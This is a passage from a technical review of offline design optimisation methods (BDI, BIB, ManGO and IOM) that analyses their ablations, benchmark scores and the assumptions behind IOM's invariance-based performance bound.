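Chen and colleagues write that these versions work well but generally do worse than a single design. "Work well" is too generous for the two robot bodies, where the search returned designs worse than the best one it started with.

Their explanation is that the extra designs leave less information in the one that BDI returns. This is compatible with reading the backward mapping as dataset distillation, where more synthetic examples reproduce the data better, because distillation is evaluated on the whole set and BDI returns only one member of it. A set can predict the dataset well even if none of its members is a good design, as the pair in the three-feature example showed.

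This explanation is still inconsistent with the scores. If the other designs took over the backward mapping completely, the returned design would depend only on the forward loss, and the search using only that loss scored 0.933 on Ant. Sharing information therefore cannot lower the score to 0.323. The score also does not decline gradually as more designs share the work. On Ant it is 0.323 with two optimised designs, 0.275 with three and 0.277 with four.

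A likelier cause is that extra designs fix the slope of the backward model. When the model is trained on one design, the target score sets only the level of its predictions, and the kernel determines how they change with distance. When it is trained on two nearby designs, their target scores also determine the slope between them. If both designs are optimised, the second starts one ascent step from the first, so the forward model normally predicts a higher score for it. Both still have a target of 10, which forces the backward model to be flat in the direction in which the forward model rises.

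Including a fixed past design can make the predicted score change far too steeply with similarity to the proposal. For example, if the fixed design has a standardised score of 1.76, the proposal has its target of 10, and their similarity is 0.9 (a design's similarity to itself is 1), the ridge formula gives the fixed design a weight of −38 and the proposal a weight of 44. A proposal on its own would have a weight of 10. If a past design's similarity to the proposal increases by 0.1, its predicted score therefore rises by 4.4 instead of 1. The backward loss becomes very sensitive to small changes in the proposal and can outweigh the forward loss. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Lowering the weight of the backward loss when there are several designs would be a simple test.

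### Sequences and language-model features

The backward mapping did not improve the best scores on the DNA and protein tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because BDI's kernel compares sequences only by length and angle, which ignores how neighbouring letters interact. They therefore repeated the ablation with features from DNABERT and ProtBERT, two language models pre-trained on large collections of DNA and protein sequences.

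GFP did not separate the variants, which all again scored 0.864, the value that BDI also reaches with any of the six targets. Chen and colleagues added five protein tasks. They trained each task's oracle on all the measurements and gave the method only the worse-scoring half, though they describe SUMO's split only as the bottom half of about 2,000 samples. LACT concerns the stability of an enzyme, AMP short proteins that act against pathogens, ALIP and LEV the activity of two other enzymes, and SUMO how well variants of a human protein restore cell growth. They also included a version of TF Bind 8 with 5,000 past designs instead of about 32,900.

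| Task | Both losses | No backward loss | No forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| TF Bind 8, reduced | 0.957 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| LACT | 0.820 | 0.550 | −0.134 |
| AMP | 0.772 | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| ALIP | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.659 |
| LEV | 0.859 | 0.556 | 0.577 |
| SUMO | 1.489 | 0.596 | 0.773 |

Here the full method performs best on every task, and the backward loss adds 0.24 on average, compared with 0.03 in the original ablation. A backward prediction depends entirely on similarities to one design, so it makes sense that better similarities help it more.

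The evidence is weaker than the size of the gains suggests, because Chen and colleagues report no spread for their scores and the largest gains come from tasks where a trained model, the oracle, scores the designs. The largest gain, on SUMO, relies on the oracle with the fewest training examples, and the score of 1.489 is far above any in its data. TF Bind 8 is the only task where every sequence has been measured, and the gain there is 0.034 with the full dataset and 0.057 with the reduced one.

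### BIB: a kernel from a pre-trained language model

In 2023 Chen and colleagues developed this idea into BIB, a version of bidirectional learning for biological sequences. A pre-trained model's weights store what it learned from millions of sequences, but BDI's fixed kernel cannot use those weights.

BIB replaces the infinitely wide network with a pre-trained language model plus a linear output layer that predicts the score. Chen and colleagues linearise this finite network so that the ridge formula still applies, much as the NTK linearises an infinitely wide network around its random starting weights. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a kernel parameterised by a biological language model. The code published with the paper, GGchen1997's *BIB*, uses DNABERT for DNA, and ProtBERT and Prot-T5 for proteins.

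Chen and colleagues set the weight of each mapping using an auxiliary model's predictions as a weak signal, since the weight cannot be tuned on true scores. This is another nested problem, in which the inner level updates the sequence for a given weight and the outer level adjusts the weight. They set the learning rate similarly. The auxiliary model learns from the same past designs as the surrogate, so it may share the surrogate's errors on unfamiliar sequences.

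Zhang, a co-author of both methods, reports the best scores on five tasks. Two are reduced versions of the TF Bind tasks, and the other three involve the fluorescent protein avGFP, a protein from the shell of the virus AAV, and the enzyme E4B.

| Task | Plain gradient ascent | BDI | BIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8, reduced | 0.941 | 0.823 | 0.952 |
| TF Bind 10, reduced | 0.630 | 0.678 | 0.639 |
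| avGFP | 0.873 | 0.913 | 1.060 |
| AAV | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.501 |
| E4B | 0.224 | 1.219 | 1.255 |

BIB beats BDI on four tasks but loses to it on TF Bind 10, which Zhang does not explain. The loss may be because a ten-letter sequence contains little of the longer structure that a language model learns from genomes. BIB beats plain gradient ascent by only about 0.01 on both DNA tasks, and Zhang gives no spread, so these margins could be noise. On E4B, BDI had already achieved nearly all of BIB's improvement over gradient ascent.

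BIB's mean rank was 2.4 among 12 methods, and it was best on three of the five tasks. Zhang notes that gradient-based methods generally did worse on AAV than generative and evolutionary ones, perhaps because AAV has a much smaller design space than the other two proteins.

Zhang attributes the improvement over BDI to the language model, but BIB also weights the mappings differently. Comparing BIB at a fixed weight with BDI would separate the two effects. The published code has settings for this comparison and for running the forward or backward mapping alone.

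Other researchers have used pre-trained models without the backward mapping. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) describes a search for a varied set of good sequences in UTR, TF Bind 10 and GFP. Pre-trained models of RNA, DNA and proteins guide the mutations and estimate how biologically plausible each sequence is. This estimate restrains the search, as the backward mapping does in BDI, but it draws on millions of natural sequences, whereas the backward mapping uses only the scored dataset.

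### Later models that work in both directions

Some later generative models also link designs and scores in both directions, but with a different meaning of "backward". *Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ManGO, which uses a diffusion model, a model that learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to examples, so that it can turn pure noise into a new example.

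Most diffusion methods for offline design generate a design while holding the desired score fixed as a condition. ManGO joins each past design and its score into one vector and trains a single diffusion model on these vectors. Each denoising step updates the design and the score to fit each other's current values. After training, a user can request a score and get a design, or supply a design and get a predicted score. The user can also restrict the design, for example to part of its permitted range.

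Like BDI, ManGO uses a high target score chosen in advance and requires design and score to agree. It does not use BDI's backward mapping, which trains a model on the proposal alone and tests whether that model predicts the dataset. ManGO's backward direction generates designs from scores, like Kumar and Levine's inverse model. It also has no kernel or closed form, and it starts from noise instead of a past design.

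This difference matters when a proposal lies far from the data. BDI rechecks each proposal against the recorded scores, although the check is weak when the target score is too high. In ManGO, the dataset influences a proposal only through the trained weights. The same network produces both the design and its score, so the two can be consistent with each other and both be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues show that ManGO can extrapolate in some cases. They trained it on the Branin function after removing the best 40 per cent of the data, and it still recovered the locations of the missing optima. On Superconductor they compared it with DDOM, a diffusion method that treats the score as a fixed condition. The best of 128 ManGO designs scored more than 0.1 higher than DDOM's best, whether they withheld the top 10 per cent of the data or the top 70 per cent. With only one design per method, ManGO had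 no clear advantage when they withheld 30 per cent or more.

Their comparison on Design-Bench includes BDI. The table gives ManGO's scores with standard guidance.

| Task | BDI | ManGO |
|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.508 ± 0.013 | 0.523 ± 0.040 |
| Ant | 0.963 ± 0.000 | 0.960 ± 0.017 |
| D'Kitty | 0.941 ± 0.000 | 0.971 ± 0.004 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.973 ± 0.000 | 0.985 ± 0.004 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.658 ± 0.000 | 0.673 ± 0.033 |

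ManGO is clearly ahead on D'Kitty and TF Bind 8, but the differences on the other three tasks are smaller than the spread of its scores. A second version, which uses the model's own rewards to choose between denoising paths, raises the score on Superconductor to 0.543 and on Ant to 0.968.

Zhou and colleagues also had information that a real user would lack. In the Branin demonstration they asked the model for a score of 0.398, the function's true minimum. For the Design-Bench tasks they list a preferred score of 1.0, the best score in the full data, including the withheld designs. BDI's target of 10 can be set without this information.

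## Invariant representations of designs and data

BDI constrains the design, whereas IOM mainly changes the surrogate, by controlling which properties of a design can affect its predicted score. A neural network computes a prediction in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the design *x* into a feature vector *φ*(*x*), called the representation, and its final layers, called the head, turn the features into a score:

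$$\hat f(x)=h(\varphi(x))$$

Two designs with the same features get the same prediction, however much they differ otherwise. A representation is invariant if the features of the proposed designs have the same distribution as those of the designs in the dataset. Someone who saw only a design's features could then only guess whether it was proposed or came from the dataset.

In the toy problem, the representation *φ*(*x*) = |*x* − 3| is invariant because it gives the features 3, 2, 1 for the past designs 0, 1 and 2, and 1, 2, 3 for the runaway proposals 4, 5 and 6. It also keeps all the information needed to predict the true score, 6*x* − *x*², which equals 9 − *φ*². A representation that equals 0 for every design is invariant too, but the head can then only predict the data's average score, 4.33, for every design. The three past designs don't steer training towards |*x* − 3|, because they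 contain no information about scores beyond *x* = 2.

### Domain-adversarial training

The training method comes from work on image classifiers. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, had labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain. In their network, one set of features feeds two classifiers. The label predictor learns what the image shows, and the domain classifier learns which domain it came from. The layers that compute the features train to help the label predictor and to hinder the domain classifier, so they minimise

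$$L_{\text{label}}-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}$$

while the domain classifier minimises *L*_domain. To train everything at once, Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −*λ* on the way back. A longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), gave the approach its usual name.

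The discrepancy in Ben-David and colleagues' bound depends on where two models disagree, and they estimate it with a domain classifier. Any two models define a rule that sorts inputs by whether the models agree on them. If the domain classifier can express every such rule, the best separation it can achieve is an upper bound on the discrepancy. The discrepancy is therefore small when even the best domain classifier cannot tell the domains apart from the features.

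The table shows the percentage of target images that the classifier got right with and without this training.

| Source | Target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | the same digits blended with photographs | 57.5 | 81.5 | 98.9 |
| Synthetic digits | photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 86.7 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| Photographed house numbers | handwritten digits | 59.2 | 71.1 | 99.5 |
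| Synthetic traffic signs | photographed traffic signs | 74.0 | 88.7 | 99.9 |

The method failed when Ganin and Lempitsky adapted from handwritten digits to house numbers, which vary much more. Before adaptation, a network trained on the handwritten digits gave the two domains clearly separate features. The features already overlapped much more when the network was trained on house numbers, and adaptation in that direction worked.

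### Balanced patients

The same idea arises in estimating the effect of a medical treatment. The data show how each patient did on the medication they received, but not how they would have done on the other one. In *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference*, Johansson, Shalit and Sontag (2016) treat the observed pairs of patient and treatment as the source domain and the same patients with the opposite treatment as the target domain. If almost no men in the data received medication A, a prediction of how men respond to it is very likely to be wrong, so Johansson et al. argue for using gender more cautiously.

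Johansson and colleagues add two penalties to the prediction error. The first is the discrepancy between the features of the observed patient-treatment pairs and those of the pairs in which each patient has the other treatment. For linear models, reducing it amounts to matching the average features of treated and untreated patients. The second keeps the prediction for each unobserved outcome close to the outcome of the most similar patient who received that treatment. They left this penalty out of their neural networks because it did not improve them.

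The balancing method was tested on simulated outcomes, because nobody can check a counterfactual prediction on real patients. On data from an infant health programme with 747 subjects, the error in the estimated effect for an individual was 1.7 with balancing and 2.0 for an ordinary network. On a simulation of 5,000 news items read on phones or desktops, the errors were 2.0 and 2.8. The balanced network also takes in the treatment at a later layer than the ordinary one, so the balancing penalty may not account for the whole gain. Errors were lowest when the penalty's weight was near 1.

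Johansson and colleagues warn that a feature which differs between the groups can still predict the outcome very well, and that a method should not always discard it. This warning applies even more to design, because the property that distinguishes a better robot from past robots may be what makes it better. A penalty on all differences between proposals and data also discourages useful differences.

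Researchers still use balanced features to estimate treatment effects. In *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025), which studies treatments given over time, one network learns to predict the next treatment from the representation, and a penalty trains the representation so that the network cannot do this.

### IOM's objective

Qi and colleagues apply the idea to a target domain that the search itself produces. Let *μ* be a distribution of proposed designs. IOM has an outer problem, which chooses *μ*, and an inner problem, which trains the surrogate:

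$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[h(\varphi(x))\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad (h,\varphi)=\arg\min_{h,\varphi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(h(\varphi(x_i))-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\text{disc}\big(\varphi(D),\varphi(\mu)\big)$$

The sum is the regression loss on the dataset *D*, and the second term is the discrepancy between the features of the data and those of the proposals. The weight *λ* controls the trade-off between accuracy and invariance, and is unrelated to the *λ* in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. At *λ* = 0, training is ordinary regression. If *λ* is very large, training can reduce the discrepancy to zero by giving every design the same features, and the surrogate then predicts the average score for all of them.

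Because the inner problem contains *μ*, each distribution of proposals has its own surrogate. If the distribution is far from the data, the representation must drop whatever separates the proposals from the data, and some of that information also separates good designs from bad ones. The representation loses less when the distribution is closer to the data. The outer problem should therefore favour proposals that the surrogate scores highly without requiring the representation to lose too much information.

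### 128 moving designs

Solving the inner problem separately for every candidate *μ* would require a full training run each time. Qi and colleagues run the two problems together instead. They represent *μ* by 128 designs, called particles, which start from designs in the dataset and move as the surrogate trains. Each round has three updates:

1. The discriminator, a small network that plays the part of the domain classifier, trains to tell the features of the particles from those of a batch of past designs.
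2. The representation and the head train to reduce the regression loss plus *λ* times the discrepancy that the discriminator measures.
3. Each particle moves a short way along the gradient of its current predicted score.

COMs also trains against designs that gradient ascent reaches, but it restarts each ascent from the dataset. IOM's particles keep their positions from one round to the next, so the target domain changes gradually and the discriminator can adapt to it. IOM uses 128 particles, the number of candidates that the Design-Bench protocol allows.

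IOM's alternating scheme only approximates the two-level objective. Each particle follows the gradient of the current surrogate, which doesn't account for how the particle's new position will change the surrogate in the next round of training. BDI can compute exactly how moving a design changes the trained model, because its kernel model has a closed form.

### What a discriminator loss of 0.25 means

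IOM uses the loss from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. In IOM the representation has the generator's role, and features take the place of images. Write *q* for the discriminator's output, which should be 1 for past designs and 0 for particles. Its loss is

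$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(q(\varphi(x))-1)^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[q(\varphi(x))^2\big]$$

The older choice was the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. Mao and colleagues point out that it gives the generator almost no gradient for a sample that the discriminator classifies as real, even if the sample is still far from the real data. If the discriminator's raw output is 6, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about 0.0025, while that of half the squared error from a target of 1 is 5. The squared error therefore keeps moving the sample towards the real data, which is useful in IOM because particles can move a long way from the dataset.

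Mao and colleagues derive the best possible discriminator. For a given feature vector, its output is the share of the total probability that comes from the data:

$$q^*=\frac{p_D}{p_D+p_\mu}$$

Here *p*_D and *p*_μ are the probability densities of that feature vector among past designs and among particles. If the two distributions are identical, *q*\* is ½ everywhere, and the loss is ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼ = 0.25. If they do not overlap, the discriminator is always right and the loss is 0. The IOM paper gives the loss for identical distributions as 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another. The first is correct if the loss includes the two factors of ½, and the second if it omits them.

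To see what the values in between mean, suppose the representation has a single feature with two possible values, A and B. If 80 per cent of past designs have A and 80 per cent of particles have B, the best discriminator sorts 80 per cent of each group correctly, and its loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The loss also limits how much better than the data the particles can look. If the surrogate's predictions have a standard deviation of at most 1 in both groups, the average prediction for the particles can exceed the average for the data by at most

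$$\sqrt{\frac1L-4}$$

where *L* is the loss of the best discriminator. This formula is not in the IOM paper. It follows from the expression for *q*\* and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two-valued feature reaches the limit exactly.

| Share sorted correctly (two-valued feature) | Discriminator loss | Largest possible gap in average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | no limit |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.67 |
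| 80% | 0.16 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

The loss changes slowly near 0.25. At 0.24, which looks almost perfect, the discriminator can still classify 60 per cent of the designs correctly, and the particles can look 0.41 standard deviations better than the data.

A discriminator that always outputs ½ has a loss of exactly 0.25, so this value can mean either that the features match or that the discriminator is too weak or too little trained to separate them. Ganin and Lempitsky point out the same problem with their domain classifier, whose loss measures dissimilarity only if the classifier is trained optimally. In IOM the particles move in every round, so the discriminator is always slightly out of date.

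The IOM paper also gives the number of features inconsistently, as 64 in one place and 128 in another. The difference could affect how easily the discriminator separates the groups. If the features of 128 particles and a batch of 128 past designs came from the same distribution, a linear classifier with 128 features could still separate the two sets perfectly about half the time because of chance differences, but with 64 features it almost never could. Such chance separation would be harder for a discriminator trained on many batches of past designs.

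### How a distant design loses its appeal

Suppose the scores are standardised so that the average past design scores 0, and the best scores 1.7. An ordinary surrogate predicts 4 for a design far from the data, and gradient ascent moves a particle there. The particle's features are unlike those of any past design, so the discriminator easily distinguishes them from the past designs' features and the penalty is large.

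Training lowers the penalty by moving the particle's features in among those of the past designs. The head still has to fit the past scores, so its prediction for typical features is near 0. As the particle's features become typical, its prediction drops from 4 towards 0. Once the prediction has fallen 58 per cent of the way, it is below 1.7, and the best past design has a higher prediction than the particle. The prediction then decreases from that design out to the particle, so gradient ascent moves the particle back. As the particle returns, the discriminator has less to separate, and the representation can again use the information it had to drop.

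Invariance pulls predictions towards the average score in the data. If the features of the particles and of the data have the same distribution, so do the predictions, because the head computes them from the features alone. The average prediction for the particles then equals the average prediction for the data, which for a least-squares fit is the average score. By contrast, pessimism through a conservative penalty can push an unfamiliar design's prediction well below the average.

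Exact invariance would also give every distribution of particles an average prediction of 0, leaving the outer problem with nothing to optimise. IOM therefore needs a value of *λ* that leaves a gap. With a discriminator loss of 0.24, the largest gap is 0.41, while the best available design in Ant scores 1.76 on this scale. IOM can still find designs better than that, because the surrogate's slope may point in the right direction even if its values are compressed. But compression would make the particles' average predicted score a poor estimate of their true quality.

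The particle turns back only if the representation can change the features of distant designs without changing those of the best past designs in the same way. A linear model can't do this. Suppose the prediction is *ax*, the past designs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each design's true score equals *x*. An ordinary fit gives *a* = 1. Now suppose all the particles are at *x*_p, and training also penalises the squared difference between the average predictions for the particles and the past designs, with weight *λ*, as a simple stand-in for the discriminator. Training then gives *a* = 1/(1 + *λx*_p²). The table shows the result for *λ* = 0.1.

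| Position of the particles | Slope *a* after training | Predicted score of the particles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| 3.16 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

An exact solution of the two-level objective puts the particles at 3.16, where the predicted score is highest. The alternating algorithm instead keeps moving them outwards, more and more slowly, because the slope is positive in every row. At *x* = 4 their prediction has fallen from 4 to 1.54, but the prediction for the best past design has fallen from 1.7 to 0.65, so the particles still look better. Unlike a straight line, a neural network can bring the features of distant designs back towards typical values, but the penalty does not force it to. If the network shrinks all features together, as the linear model does, IOM only slows the search down.

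### Choosing *λ* without true scores

A user needs to set *λ* and decide when to stop training without measuring any proposed designs. The validation error, which is the surrogate's error on past designs held back from training, is not enough by itself because it only covers designs like those in the dataset. Johansson and colleagues had the same difficulty, since counterfactual outcomes are not observed for real patients, so they chose their settings on simulated data.

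Qi and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the dataset and the discriminator:

1. Train IOM with several values of *λ*, and record the discriminator loss and the validation error during each run.
2. Discard the values of *λ* whose features are not nearly invariant, which means those whose discriminator loss is too far from 0.25.
3. Among the remaining runs, choose the one with the lowest validation error.
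4. Use the validation error to choose the stopping point within that run as well.

The stopping point matters more here than in ordinary training. The particles move in every round, so it determines both the surrogate and the designs that the method returns.

The rule builds on Ganin and Lempitsky's finding that adaptation tends to succeed when the error on held-out source images is low and the domain classifier's error is high. They suggest watching both errors but don't say how to weigh one against the other. Qi and colleagues settle this by putting invariance first. The two errors are related to the first two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the source error and the discrepancy, but neither depends on the final term.

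The made-up runs below show why the order matters. Scores are standardised, so a surrogate that predicts the average score for every design has a validation error of 1.

| *λ* | Discriminator loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Selecting by validation error alone would give *λ* = 0, the ordinary surrogate that IOM was meant to improve on. Selecting the most invariant run would give *λ* = 100, whose surrogate has learned nothing. The rule selects *λ* = 1 when the filter accepts losses above 0.2, but would select *λ* = 0.1 if the threshold were 0.1.

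Validation error usually rises with *λ*, because the penalty competes with the fit. The rule therefore tends to select the smallest *λ* that passes the filter, so the strictness of the filter largely decides the outcome. The IOM paper is inconsistent about this strictness, describing the runs that pass as the top 15 per cent, as three out of seven, and as 45 per cent. Three out of seven is 43 per cent, which roughly matches the last figure, but 15 per cent of seven is about one run, which would leave no others to compare by validation error.

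Qi and colleagues compare the rule with other offline rules and with tuning on true scores. Tuning on true scores picks the best run by definition, so no offline rule that selects from the same runs can beat it. Their headline results are also at this upper limit because they chose *λ* by evaluating proposals with the benchmark's true-score function, which the Design-Bench protocol forbids and a real user could not do.

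This kind of selection can raise a score even if *λ* has no effect. If seven settings were equally good and differed only by noise, the best of them would on average be 1.35 standard errors above their common mean. That matters here because many methods on the benchmark differ by less than the spread between runs. The headline results are therefore evidence of what IOM can achieve with a well-chosen *λ*, and probably overstate what someone using the offline rule would get.

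### Later uses

Later researchers have used IOM mostly as a component or a baseline. It extends easily to problems with several scores, such as designing a material that is both strong and light, because a user can train one IOM surrogate for each score. The search then produces a set of designs that can't improve on one score without getting worse on another. *Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses this form of IOM as a baseline, alongside COMs.

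*Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 16 synthetic test functions. It measures how far the best of 256 proposals lie from a reference set of trade-offs, so lower is better. The average distance is 0.36 for plain surrogates, 0.40 with COMs and 0.32 with IOM. COMs has the highest average mainly because of one function, where its distance is 0.90, compared with 0.13 for plain surrogates.

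IOM has a smaller distance than the plain surrogates on seven functions, a larger one on six and the same on three. It helps most where the plain surrogates do badly, for example reducing a distance from 0.76 to 0.42, and tends to hurt slightly where they already do well. This is what one would expect from a penalty that removes information whether or not the surrogate needs correcting. The paper proposes a different method, so its comparison of IOM with COMs is independent.

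Qi and colleagues present design as one case of a wider problem that also includes offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an action in a given situation replaces the design, and its long-term reward replaces the score. The natural extension of IOM would train features that have the same distribution for the recorded actions and the actions the new policy prefers.

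The IOM paper leaves the extension to reinforcement learning to future work, and it would be harder than the design problem. A design is scored once, but an action also changes which situations the agent meets next, so a small shift at each step can grow into a large one. The long-term reward also has no recorded value to fit, so most methods estimate it from the model's own predictions for later steps. Errors in those predictions would then enter the regression loss, which in IOM uses only measured scores. Some researchers in offline reinforcement learning have since treated the problem as domain adaptation, as an alternative to conservative estimates of the reward.

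## What the guarantee for invariance assumes and where it fails

Qi and colleagues support IOM with a lower bound on the average true score of the designs it proposes. In outline, for a distribution of proposals *μ* and a surrogate *f̂*(*x*) = *h*(*φ*(*x*)), the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)]-(2C+1)\,\text{disc}\big(\varphi(D),\varphi(\mu)\big)-\varepsilon$$

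Here *C* is the most that the head's prediction can change per unit of distance between feature vectors, and *ε* covers the remaining errors, such as the surrogate's error on past designs. In IOM, the search for better proposals raises the first term on the right of the bound, the invariance penalty reduces the second, and the regression loss reduces part of *ε*.

The 2*C* in the coefficient 2*C* + 1 follows if the true score of every design is *h*\*(*φ*(*x*)) for some ideal head *h*\* that, like *h*, changes by at most *C* per unit of distance. The surrogate's error, *h* − *h*\*, then changes by at most 2*C* per unit, so its average over the proposals exceeds its average over the data by at most 2*C* times the discrepancy. This argument needs a discrepancy like the Wasserstein distance, which limits how far the averages of such a function can differ between two groups.

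The proof assumes that one representation and head are accurate for every candidate distribution of proposals, that the heads have a limited slope, and that the trained solution changes continuously with the penalty weight *λ*.

### One representation for every set of proposals

The first premise is mild if it only requires an accurate representation and head to exist, because a large enough network can approximate almost any objective. But training uses only the scores of past designs, and several representations may fit those equally well. If the premise is instead about the representation that training finds, it assumes most of what the bound is meant to prove.

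In the toy problem, two different representations have the same IOM training loss. The first is |*x* − 3|. The second is a zigzag that rises from 0 to 2 as *x* goes from 0 to 2, falls back to 0 at *x* = 4 and rises again to 2 at *x* = 6. A small ReLU network can compute either one.

| Design *x* | Group | True score | Feature \|*x* − 3\| | Prediction | Zigzag feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
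| 0 | data | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | data | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | data | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | proposal | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | proposal | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | proposal | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Both representations fit the data exactly and give the proposals the same features as the data, so the regression loss and the discrepancy are zero. Both also correctly predict an average of 4.33 for the proposals. But the zigzag gives the worst proposal, *x* = 6, the same features as the best past design, so it reverses the ranking.

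An average can hide this mistake, but a designer tests the proposals that look best. A laboratory that could run only one test would choose *x* = 6, which scores 0. A laboratory that could test all three would still find *x* = 4, unless gradient ascent had already moved that particle to *x* = 6, which can happen because the zigzag surrogate's prediction rises all the way there. The discriminator cannot prevent this because it compares the two groups as wholes, so reshuffling the features among 128 particles leaves its loss unchanged.

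Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave the first widely known example of this kind. Their source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Their target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" is right on both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the two sets of features coincide, but class 1 is then the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Every classifier that uses these features is wrong on exactly one domain at each point, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and a lower source error means a higher target error.

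The transformation raises the last term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound from 0 to 1. This term is the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve, and it cannot be observed. Training reduces the first two terms but does not reveal that the last one has grown.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) reached the same conclusion independently in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. In their example, each input has two coordinates and its class depends only on the sign of the second. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Either coordinate alone is an invariant feature and predicts the source perfectly, but on the target a model that uses the second is always right and one that uses the first is always wrong.

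A design dataset could easily contain such a pattern. Suppose that every long-legged robot in the dataset had a light body, and that only weight affects performance. A surrogate that predicts performance from leg length fits the data as well as one that uses weight, and the search then proposes long-legged robots with heavy bodies.

The 2019 paper by Johansson and colleagues also shows that invariance methods can be consistent, meaning that they reach the right answer given enough data, only if some representation has the same distribution in both domains and determines the correct answer in both. This condition is not sufficient, because their two-coordinate example satisfies it and the methods can still fail there. IOM's first premise is similarly that a good solution exists, but nothing in the dataset identifies that solution.

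Such failures can occur even though a design problem has a fixed objective *f*, because *f* assigns scores to designs, whereas the head takes features as input. When a representation merges several designs into one feature vector, the average true score for that vector depends on which of the designs are present. With the zigzag, a feature of 0 corresponds to a score of 0 in the data and 8 among the proposals, so no ideal head *h*\* exists.

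### Limited slopes and smooth dependence on λ

The second premise limits the slope of the head. Any fixed ReLU network has such a limit, but its size depends on the trained weights, and the bound is useful only if the limit is small. The limit must also hold for the ideal head, which nobody can inspect. If two designs have nearly the same features but very different true scores, the ideal head must be very steep between them.

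The limit prevents training from reducing the discrepancy just by shrinking the features. Dividing every feature by ten also divides the Wasserstein distance between the two groups by ten. The head then has to be ten times steeper to make the same predictions, so the product of *C* and the discrepancy stays the same. If training does not control *C*, a small discrepancy alone is not evidence that the predictions for proposals resemble those for the data.

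The third premise allows the proof to adjust *λ* continuously and choose its best value. If the solution jumps as *λ* changes, the value that the proof needs may not exist. In a model with one feature and a prediction of *ax*, a Wasserstein penalty reduces the slope *a* gradually to zero as *λ* grows. A discriminator, however, separates the groups equally well whether the feature is *x* or *x*/1,000, so its penalty stays constant until the slope is exactly zero. With standardised scores and a true score equal to *x*, the best solution therefore jumps from the ordinary surrogate to a constant prediction when the penalty rises above 1, with no intermediate slopes.

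Unlike this model, a real network can mix only part of the particles' features with the data's, and gradient descent may stop before the exact optimum. Both effects make the path smoother in practice, but the premise does not include them. Networks also have many solutions of similar quality, such as the two representations in the table, and a small change in *λ* could move training from one to another.

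### Why the bound cannot certify an improvement

Even if all three premises hold, the bound cannot show that the proposals are better than the data. The argument for this is not in the paper by Qi and colleagues, but it uses only their premises.

The head changes by at most *C* per unit of feature distance, so the average prediction for the proposals exceeds the average prediction for the data by at most *C* times the discrepancy. For a least-squares fit, the average prediction for the data is the data's average score, *ȳ*. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore at most

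$$\bar y+C\,\text{disc}-(2C+1)\,\text{disc}-\varepsilon\;=\;\bar y-(C+1)\,\text{disc}-\varepsilon$$

The guaranteed score never exceeds the data's average. It is highest when the discrepancy is zero, so maximising the guarantee would not favour designs outside the dataset.

The guarantee also weakens as the predicted gain grows. If the surrogate predicts an average gain of *g* over the data, the discrepancy must be at least *g*/*C*. The proof then subtracts at least 2*g* + *g*/*C* from that gain, which leaves a guaranteed gain of at most −*g* − *g*/*C*. With *C* = 1 and a predicted gain of one standard deviation, the proof guarantees at best that the proposals are no more than two standard deviations worse than average.

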